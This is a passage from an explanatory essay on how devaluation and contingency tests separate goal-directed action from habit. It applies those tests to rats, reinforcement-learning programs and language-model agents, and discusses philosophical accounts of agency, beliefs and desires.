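5. Give the same tests to a told copy.
6. Silence the pathway inside the agent that links the cue directly to the response, and test again.

The two explanations make different predictions about an agent that keeps responding for the devalued outcome.

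| | Weak goal-directed control | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | The agent persists about equally after short and long training | The agent persists only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent still persists | The agent becomes sensitive to devaluation |

Text about habits describes behavior that persists after long training even though knowledge is intact, so other models might predict the habit pattern in the first two rows. Silencing is more informative because it changes the agent but not the text it reads. However, it requires an agent whose goal-directed and habitual components can be separated, and an ordinary language model may not be divided that way. The experimenter would also have to check that the silenced agent still responds for the valued outcome,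 because if it stops responding altogether, silencing may just have damaged it.

The snack experiments in people revealed a weakness in the prediction about training length. If brief training is enough to form a habit, an agent with a strong habit will also persist as much after short training as after long training. The experimenter should therefore test copies of the agent from many points in training, starting early enough to find one that is still sensitive to devaluation.

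In silent devaluation, further training is meant to teach the agent that an outcome has lost its value, without telling it so. The reward in this kind of training is a score that adjusts the agent's weights, and the agent may never see it. The outcome should therefore be something the agent can read about, such as a gold coin. The agent should also encounter the worthless coin without making the response that used to earn it, because otherwise the new training could weaken that response directly. Comparing this method with telling the agent that gold is worthless would help explain why a response persists. An agent that stops making the response when told, but not after the silent phase, probably failed to learn the new value. Its persistence would resemble that of a rat that has not tasted a food since it was devalued.

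Schulz and Scheuber mention an earlier experiment of theirs with 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. This suggests that a language model can be affected by whether its actions cause its rewards, although the researchers did not run a told copy. The experiment does not show that either copy acted because of what it expected its actions to cause.

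### A language model in grid worlds

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal. On the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares), about 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest (15 by 15).

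The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by mirroring, rotating or transposing each one, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, so the agent did not seem to rely on particular layouts. This is some evidence for the belief condition, because the agent chose different moves when different moves led to the goal. But an agent could get the same result by following a general rule, such as "move towards the goal symbol and go around walls", without predicting what each move would cause.

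#### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to collect a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. In versions with the key but no door, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

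Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from text that keys usually mean progress in games. It may therefore have gone for the key even when the task gave it no reason to. This bears on the desire condition, because the key was no longer worth collecting. The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the agent's behaviour depended largely on whether it needed the key. The remaining 17% resembles the pressing that remains in rats after devaluation.

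The remaining 17% is weak evidence of habit. The agent may have mistakenly believed that it needed the key, and the researchers had not trained it to collect keys. In the grid with two paths, collecting the key added no steps, so an agent aiming only for the goal had no reason to avoid it. A better test would penalize collecting the key, for example by deducting points, and compare agents with different amounts of practice at collecting keys.

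#### Maps and plans inside the model

The researchers also trained probes to look for a map in the model's activity. A probe that could detect complex patterns correctly identified about 70% of squares as walls, open squares, the goal or the agent. A simple linear probe identified only 39% correctly on the 11 by 11 grids. The more complex probe usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids.

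This map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. An agent that makes such a move may be pursuing the goal with a false belief about where it is. But two of the four moves often lead closer to a goal, so an inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by chance. The agent's moves also agreed slightly better with the real grid than with the recovered map.

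Other probes were used to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activity at a single moment. After the model had written out its reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat because routes follow patterns. For example, an agent rarely moves left and then straight back to the right.

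The maps and plans are relevant to the belief condition because an agent needs this kind of information to predict where its moves lead. But the evidence that the language-model agent uses it is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid. By contrast, changing the plans inside the Sokoban agent made it carry out different plans.

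None of the probes tested the desire condition, because the goal was always worth reaching.

### Two measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to quantify an agent's goal-directedness. The two measures below are based on a broader definition of the term than the one used in the devaluation literature, and neither was designed to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits.

#### Predictability from a goal

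In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their measure compares predictions based on a possible goal with predictions made by chance.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. To make predictions based on the cheese, they consider every level of success, from never reaching it to always reaching it. At each level, they assume that the mouse's choices are otherwise as random as possible. They then use the level that best predicts the real mouse:

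Score = average of ln P(action | goal) − ln(1/number of actions)

P(action | goal) is the probability the prediction assigned to the action the mouse took. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction assigns that choice a probability of 0.8. The average of ln P(action | goal) is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random between the two actions gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

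A habit can also get the maximum score. Suppose a lamp lights up on the side with the cheese, and after long training the left lamp triggers a left turn in the mouse and the right lamp triggers a right turn. This mouse always reaches the cheese and scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that turns because it wants the cheese.

If an experimenter makes the cheese repulsive while each mouse is away from the lamps, the goal-directed mouse starts avoiding the cheese, while the habitual mouse still follows the lamps. If the researchers then recalculate the scores assuming that both mice want to avoid the cheese, both still score 0.69, because the measure gives the same score to a mouse that always acts against a goal as to one that always achieves it.

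MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible correction that makes the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. The habitual mouse would then score −0.69 and the goal-directed mouse 0.69. Researchers could therefore use the corrected measure to detect the habit, but only if they changed the value of the cheese and scored the mice again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the conditions where they observe it, and suggest that intervening might help separate true goals from spurious ones.

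The score also depends on which goals the researchers think the agent might have. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If researchers consider enough possible goals, any system that always gives the same answer seems to have the goal of giving that answer.

#### Use of available capability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

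Score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it helped to take several. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it were equally accurate in the larger task. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own towers 16 cm, the model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

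The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate height as part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than they could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. All eight models are now old, so the scores are less useful than the method.

A high score does not rule out habit. A model that has learned to measure every block ten times might score 1 and keep measuring after the tower's height stopped mattering. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with the simpler method of counting a model's measurements. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so repeated measurements may not be deliberate. A low score is also ambiguous, because training may have given the model other goals, such as keeping its answers short.

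One of their extra tests comes closer to devaluation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse, which suggests that its behaviour depended on the value the prompt gave the result. But the test had no second outcome that kept its value, so it could not distinguish a response to one outcome's lower value from a general loss of effort. The model may also have imitated text about people who had been told not to bother.

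#### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer of behaviour has to decide what the goal might be. Arghal and colleagues summarise this objection as a problem with goals that are vague, broad or uncertain, or that involve several agents. A researcher who probes inside the system for a goal also has to decide what would count as one. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

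Their objection is strongest against a single score for how goal-directed an agent is in general. A devaluation test measures only whether a particular response depends on the current value of a particular outcome. The experimenter still has to choose the right outcome, and a wrong choice can make a goal-directed agent look habitual, as can happen when people want snacks to eat later. But the experimenter can test another outcome, so not every result is a matter of opinion.

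### Language models on the two-step task

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the two-step task in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), with 20 trials per simulation, described in text. They concluded that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach. The result is now mainly of historical interest. It was never strong evidence of planning, because the task had been in the scientific literature since 2011 and may have been described in GPT-3's training data, and because a few fixed rules can produce the same pattern of choices.

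*CogBench* (Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) later gave the task to more than 35 models, as one of seven experiments. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the text of the conversation. *NeuReasoner* (2026) used the same experiments to compare versions of Qwen3 with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before answering. The comparison is useful because reasoning gives a model more opportunity to work out what each choice will lead to.

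However, the version of the task in *NeuReasoner* has only about 25 trials. If 30% of transitions are rare, as in the original task, a run contains only seven or eight rare transitions, split between rewarded and unrewarded trials. A single run therefore reveals little, though researchers can combine many runs to estimate how a model usually behaves. A test this short also cannot show whether long practice replaces planning with fixed responses.

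#### Models trained to predict human choices

Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) analyses how Centaur performs the two-step task and lists mechanisms that a planner needs, including a representation of the links between choices and screens and a memory of the first choice. The list is a useful guide to what researchers should look for inside Centaur. But the paper's claim that solving the task requires planning is too strong, because simulated model-free learners won about as often as planners in the original version of the task.

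The extrapolation problem is especially clear for Centaur because it was trained to predict what people do. If people mix planning with model-free learning, a successful Centaur will reproduce that mixture. It could also correctly predict that a person will keep pressing for a worthless coin, even if it has no such habit itself.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used data from 208,021 people to measure how well models predict people's choices. Models trained only to predict text did better than versions further trained to follow instructions or to reason. The difference was small on average (d = 0.11 for instructions and 0.14 for reasoning) but appeared in almost every comparison. This fits the idea that human-like answers often come from predicting human text. It also means that how a model predicts people's choices is a poor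 guide to how it will act as an assistant.

### Automatic behaviour and built-in habits

Some recent research describes language models in terms close to habit but does not test whether their responses depend on the value of an outcome. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could learn to behave automatically. In one kind of task, a software tool failed several times after a particular cue. After some unrelated conversation, the cue returned, and the researchers checked whether the model avoided the tool on its first attempt. No model scored above 66% across all the tasks.

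A goal-directed agent would also avoid a tool that has failed. To test for a habit, the experimenter could tell the model that the tool works again, or make the failure harmless, and see whether the model still avoids the tool.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, instead built separate habitual and goal-directed controllers into an agent that simulates everyday human life. One controller finds habits that match the current situation, and the other uses a language model to imagine the results of possible actions. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total:

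Total = goal weight × expected value + habit weight × habit strength

Suppose the goal weight is 0.6 and the habit weight is 0.4. Making coffee has an expected value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.8, which gives a weighted total of 0.44. Going straight to work has an expected value of 0.7 and no habit strength, which gives 0.42, so the agent makes coffee. If an experimenter set the habit weight to zero, the totals would be 0.12 and 0.42, and the agent would go straight to work.

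Schulz and Scheuber's silencing test would therefore be easy to run on this agent. But the agent did not form its habits through practice. The researchers took 571 habitual behaviours from existing studies and data, and used language models to choose each agent's habits and their strength. Silencing the habits would show that the design works as intended, but not whether a language model develops habits when training rewards it for the same response thousands of times.

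## What a test result says about agency

A devaluation test can show that a rat presses a lever partly because it wants the food. Philosophers have asked whether such a result means that the rat has beliefs and desires, and whether it means that the rat is an agent, something that acts instead of merely being moved by its surroundings. These questions need separate answers, because some theories count a system as an agent even though it fails the test, and others exclude a system that passes.

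### When beliefs and desires explain an action

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that psychologists should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only when experiments of a particular kind support the explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief and a desire explain an action only if the action is a rational result of the two together. A rat that wants food and believes that pressing produces food has good reason to press.
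2. If that explanation is right, the action should change appropriately when the belief or the desire changes.
3. A contingency test changes what the animal has reason to believe about the action. A devaluation test changes how much it wants the outcome.
4. An action that responds appropriately to both changes warrants the explanation. An action that fails to respond, or that nobody has tested, does not.

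The argument needs both tests because we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa (Bennett, 1991, *How to read minds in behavior*). A rat that ignores its food tray may not be hungry, or it may be hungry and think the tray is empty.

An untested animal may well have beliefs and desires, but on this argument nobody yet has enough evidence to explain its behaviour by them.

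### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who studies coyote and wolf behaviour, objected in 1995 that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after food has begun to arrive just as often without a press, an experimenter could conclude that the rat does not believe that pressing produces food. But the experimenter could also still attribute that belief to the rat and change another assumption, for example by supposing that the rat enjoys pressing.

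Heyes and Dickinson accepted this in their reply. They had offered their criteria as useful in practice, not as logical proof, and they agreed that an experimenter may get a negative result by changing the wrong thing. They worried more about the opposite mistake, because people find it so natural to explain behaviour by belief and desire that they could do so even for a sunflower turning towards the sun. Such an explanation tells us little about a rat unless someone can say when it would be unacceptable.

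Independent evidence helps with this problem. *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) discusses Alexander Rosenberg's example of a man who lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. The belief could explain the action if he also thinks that someone has asked him whether the theory is true, and that lighting a cigarette means "no" in the questioner's language. But we would normally have no other evidence that he believed any of this. A man's belief that it will rain is a better explanation of why he takes an umbrella if he has also warned his friends and put his houseplants outside. Similarly, an experimenter who thinks that a rat enjoys pressing a lever can check whether it presses one that has never produced food.

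#### The dispute over omission schedules

The two sides also disagreed about omission schedules, in which responding cancels the reward. Allen and Bekoff did not think that an animal's continued responding counts against a belief that the response produces food. In Hershberger's experiment, the food cup retreated when chicks approached it, but they still reached it on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a false belief that approaching works.

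Heyes and Dickinson answered with the pigeon that alternated between pecking and holding back. The bird got food by holding back but then started pecking again, and a false belief about pecking does not explain why.

This is convincing for the pigeon. It applies less directly to the chicks, because the reply contains no evidence that they went through the same cycle. But the chicks raise a different difficulty for Allen and Bekoff. A chick could reach the cup only by walking away from it, so each success should have weakened a belief that approaching worked. The runway experiment alone can't rule out that a four-day-old chick failed to make that connection and kept the false belief.

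#### Natural behaviour and other kinds of evidence

Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. In *Cognitive Ethology*, Bekoff and Allen (1997) defend studying animals in conditions close to those in which their abilities evolved. They criticise Heyes for assuming that no field evidence could support claims about animal minds.

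Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution has fitted most behaviour to an animal's usual surroundings, so even a reflex looks sensible there. Behaviour that looks sensible may therefore come from natural selection rather than from anything the individual animal has worked out. To find out which, a researcher has to put the animal where the usual relations between actions and results no longer hold. This is a good argument for changing those relations, but not for doing so in a laboratory. A field researcher could run much the same test by making one food source distasteful, separately from the action the animals use to reach it.

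Their remaining disagreement concerns mental states that might affect behaviour without any reasoning about what to do, such as the search image a predator may have of its prey or the map a bee may have of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that such a state is about something from the animal's own point of view, unless it can guide actions that make sense given what it is about.

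Allen suggests looking for animals that can treat their own perceptions as misleading. He describes male vervet monkeys that behaved less aggressively towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through glass than when a one-way mirror hid her. The mothers later punished males they had seen misbehaving. After a few such experiences, the males paid more attention to a one-way mirror in their cage than to the infant. Allen calls the evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the monkeys understood they might be watched even when they couldn't see a watcher. Neither devaluation nor contingency degradation tests for this ability.

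Allen also warns against settling the definition of a mental state before doing the experiments. Chemists first recognised gold by properties such as its colour and density, and they revised the concept once they understood atomic structure. The two behavioural tests could have a similar role. They pick out clear cases in which a belief and a desire explain an action, but failing them is only weak evidence that an animal has no mental representations.

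### Dennett and predictive success

Daniel Dennett set an easier standard. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what makes sense given both. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, describes Dennett's argument as one of two influential cases for using the language of belief and desire more widely in animal research. According to Allen, she also complained that Dennett gave researchers too few experiments to do. Allen thinks this may be too harsh, because Dennett had suggested some.

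Ordinary training does little to separate the two standards. While a rat likes its food and the lever delivers it, we can suppose that the rat wants food and predict that it will press, whether or not its pressing is a habit. Once the food has become disgusting to the rat, the same reasoning leads us to predict that it will stop, and we will be wrong if an overtrained rat keeps pressing.

Someone who accepts Dennett's standard can treat devaluation as another situation in which to test a prediction. But Dennett does not require any particular process inside the system, whereas Heyes and Dickinson want evidence that a belief and a desire combined to cause the action. Their standard is more useful for telling goal-directed actions from habits.

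### The standard philosophical account of action

Many philosophers start from the "standard story" of action, according to which a bodily movement is an action if it results from a desire for some state of affairs and a belief that the movement will bring it about. Liljeholm shows that the psychological theory of goal-directed behaviour maps onto this account quite closely. The value of an outcome corresponds to the desire, and its probability after the action corresponds to the belief.

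The psychological theory also fills some gaps in the standard story. Jennifer Hornsby had objected that this story leaves out people's knowledge of what really causes what. In the psychological models, the belief that an action will lead to an outcome comes from how often that outcome has actually followed the action. The models also compare actions. For example, a woman who believes that the stairs lead to her office may still take the lift because it is quicker.

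However, the theory shares some of the standard story's problems. Suppose a waiter wants to drop a tray to embarrass his employer, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he drops it. A desire and a belief caused the movement, but he did not drop the tray on purpose. If he had stopped wanting to embarrass his employer, his hands would not have shaken, so a devaluation test would give the same result as for a deliberate act. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. To rule it out, one has to know how the belief and desire caused the movement, not only that they did.

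Other critics say that the standard story leaves out the agent, because it describes mental states causing movements inside a person who takes no part. No devaluation result could rebut this objection, because such a result would only confirm that the outcome's value influenced the movement.

Liljeholm thinks theories of goal-directed choice fall short of a theory of agency for a different reason. These theories can't show whether someone could still get what they want after their preferences change. She proposes instrumental divergence as an index of that ability, but not as a complete theory of agency.

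### Agency from learning about consequences

Researchers in machine learning routinely call their reinforcement-learning systems agents. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, argues that they are right to, and that many other trained systems are not agents. He begins with a theory from Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's view, an output of a system is an action if it meets three conditions:

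- It results from an internal state that is correlated with some feature of the environment.
- The system has learned to produce that kind of output when it is in that state.
- It learned to do so partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. Dretske would say that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the pecking is an action. His learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

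Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that the theory still includes too much. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned to answer "panda" when a particular pattern of activity occurs in it, because pictures of pandas produce that pattern. It therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

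Butlin attributes the difference to the kind of training. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback after each picture is the correct answer, and the system's own answer does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what the system did. The system can therefore learn to do something that earns no immediate reward but leads to a better situation. For example, picking up a key in a video game may earn no points but let the player reach a room full of treasure.

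According to Butlin, a system is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that is sensitive to how they contribute to later reward. This is minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else. A system does not have to predict anything to qualify. For example, in Monte Carlo control, a program plays a game many times, records the total reward that followed each move, and then favours moves with higher average rewards. Where a move leads affects what the program learns, even though the program never represents it.

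A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not generally qualify as an agent in Butlin's sense, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. Yet such a program could pass a devaluation test. Suppose it has learned that the left-hand machine pays gold and the right-hand one silver, and stores the value of each metal separately. If a programmer sets the value of gold to zero, the program will switch to the right-hand machine without further practice. A model-free game player, by contrast, is an agent in Butlin's sense but fails the devaluation test. The two criteria are therefore independent. Butlin says he does not mean his account to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habits.

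#### Why history matters

On this account, a system gradually becomes an agent as its training comes to explain more of what it does. It is still an agent after its developers stop training it, because its outputs still result from what it learned.

Supervised learning could be used to train a second network to copy every move of a game-playing network that learned from rewards. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, because its training did not depend on the outcomes of its moves. This is the most debatable part of his view. If the copy were perfect, no behavioural test could distinguish it from the original.

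Butlin relies on history because he thinks it explains why an agent can succeed or fail at something. Many philosophers of biology hold that a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that did so. Similarly, Butlin argues, learning from rewards can give a whole system a goal. That is a reason to consider a system's history when asking what it is supposed to achieve, but history is less useful for predicting what the system will do. Allen remarks that he would be just as likely to end his sentence with a full stop if he had been formed by accident two seconds ago.

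#### Searching a model and acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds a higher grade of agency, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Reinforcement-learning systems can act in this way if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures.

A program called R-Max performs a simple search of this kind. It keeps one table of what follows each action in each situation and another of the expected reward in each situation. Before it acts, it adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best one. If it learned that a room it used to head for is now empty, its next calculation would send it elsewhere. The devaluation test therefore comes much closer to detecting this grade of agency than to detecting minimal agency, although a system with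 stored predictions can also pass without searching.

Some philosophers mean more than this by acting for a reason. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, uses the phrase only for actions that people do partly because they are aware of their reasons as reasons. A woman who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without knowing whether she hopes to reach it in time or hopes that the driver will see her and wait. Her running has a purpose, but she is not aware of why running is a sensible way to achieve it. Butterfill thinks that rats and dogs always act in this unreflective way. A rat that passes both behavioural tests would still not act for reasons in his sense, and nothing in R-Max's tables suggests that R-Max does.

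### Language models trained with rewards

On Butlin's account, language models trained only to predict text are not agents. During this training, a model's prediction of the next word doesn't affect the text it receives next, so the model can't learn to choose words for their consequences. When people later use the model to write long passages, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it has not learned to make use of this. Even if it learned to consider several possible continuations before choosing a word, it would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

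Developers usually then train such a model with rewards. One of Butlin's examples is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from people's judgements of its answers, but he does not say whether it is an agent. The results of applying his criteria depend on what counts as an output. If each output is a whole answer, and the exchange then ends, the training resembles a slot-machine problem, because the answer does not affect the next question. If each word is an output, it changes the input for the next word, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. The model could then learn to write a word because of what it leads to.

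Training on long tasks makes a stronger case for agency. A programming agent might run a test, read the error message and correct the program, and receive a reward only when the program works. Running the test brings no reward by itself, but training can strengthen this behaviour because it helps produce a working program. Training of this kind meets Butlin's conditions.

But the model could already do much of this before it received any rewards. Programmers run tests, so the model may have learned from text that running a test comes next. If agency depends on which training explains an output, the same model might act as an agent when it runs a test but only continue a familiar kind of text when it writes a comment in the program. Comparing the model before and after reward training would show which behaviours that training changed. If developers instead trained a model to imitate records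 of a successful agent, Butlin would presumably classify it with the supervised copy of the game player, however well it performed.

To act for reasons, the model would also have to predict the results of its possible actions, evaluate those results, and use the predictions and evaluations to choose. Training on text could teach it to make the predictions. Butlin imagines a chatbot that has learned from human dialogue and can predict how a user will respond to a remark. It would still need a way to evaluate the conversations it predicts. The evidence that language-model agents use internal maps and plans in this way is still weak.

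### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. The definition does not refer to beliefs, desires or a particular kind of training. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would have lain there even if blocking the pipe had had some other effect.

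A system can satisfy this definition through retraining. Suppose a model-free game player has learned to press right because that leads to a coin. The programmer reverses the controls, so that left leads to the coin, and trains the player again. Its stored value for right falls and the one for left rises, until it presses left. It adapted when its actions had different effects, so it meets the definition of an agent.

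If the programmer reverses the controls but freezes the stored values, the player keeps pressing right and misses the coin every time. A devaluation test in extinction is similarly strict because it gives the animal no chance to retrain. Contingency degradation is less strict because a slow change in the animal's behavior during that test may be a kind of retraining.

Thus, even if a system is an agent in the causal sense, that is no reason to expect it to cope with a change after its training has stopped. Whether a system meets the causal definition also depends on what one counts as part of the system and as its effects. If someone had swapped the labels for pandas and cats before training AlexNet, it would have learned to label pandas as cats and cats as pandas. If the feedback on an answer counts as one of its effects, AlexNet seems to satisfy the definition, although Butlin excludes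 AlexNet.

### Four cases compared

The table applies these criteria to a thermostat, an overtrained rat, a game player that learned from rewards without a model, and a planning program whose programmer supplied its model.

| | Behavioural tests | Predictable from a goal | Minimal agency | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails | Yes, in normal use | No, because it does not learn | Only if its designer counts as part of the system |
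| Overtrained rat pressing a lever | Fails | Yes, until the food loses its value | Yes | Yes, with new training |
| Model-free game player | Fails once learning stops | Yes, until the rewards or controls change | Yes, even after training | Yes, with new training |
| Planning program | Passes if someone updates its model | Yes, while its model is accurate | No, because it did not learn | Yes, if someone updates its model |

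A thermostat has no information about what its signal causes, although it may seem to respond to a desire because turning down the dial makes it switch off the heating. If someone connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, the room gets colder and the thermostat goes on sending the same signal indefinitely. Allen points out that a thermostat also can't distinguish a metal coil bent by hand from one that has changed with the temperature. John McCarthy, a computer scientist, argued that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs to thermostats, but this is reasonable only by an undemanding standard such as Dennett's.

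The rat's behavioural result applies to one action in one situation. The same rat may press in a goal-directed way in another chamber or after an unexpected meal. Its habit still counts as minimal agency because the rat learned to press through a process that was sensitive to the food that followed.

The same verdicts apply to the game player as to the rat's habit, for much the same reasons. However, the rat may have knowledge of the food that it can't use when acting out of habit, whereas a simple model-free player has stored no such knowledge.

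The planning program does best on the behavioural tests, but Butlin does not consider it an agent because he thinks a program with a supplied model has little autonomy. He would consider it one if it built its own model by exploring, as R-Max does. The source of the model doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the program will change its route when a destination loses its value.

### Consciousness and moral status

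These test results don't show whether a system is conscious. R-Max could meet the behavioural criteria with two tables and some arithmetic, and the result would be the same whether or not the calculation felt like anything. Failing the tests is not evidence that a system lacks consciousness either, since people do many things out of habit while fully awake.

Some philosophical theories also separate consciousness from beliefs and desires. Ruth Millikan holds that a mental state is about something because of how similar states helped an animal's ancestors survive. As Allen explains, her theory implies that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance, might be conscious but would at first have no beliefs or desires. It also implies that a chemical signal between acacia trees can be about the antelope eating their leaves, although trees presumably have no minds.

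Psychologists measure the feeling of being in control separately. As Liljeholm describes, they ask people whether they caused an event, or test whether a voluntary action and its result seem closer together in time than they were. A person could feel in control of a habitual action as well as a goal-directed one.

Whether a being has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, also depends on the ethical question of what moral status requires. If it requires the ability to suffer, the behavioural tests measure the wrong thing. Overtraining makes a rat's lever pressing habitual, but gives no reason to think the rat is less able to feel pain. If having desires is enough, passing a devaluation test is more relevant, but it doesn't establish that the system has the kind of desires that matter morally. A route-planning program adjusts its route when its programmer changes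 the number assigned to a destination, but few people would think that this change wrongs the program.
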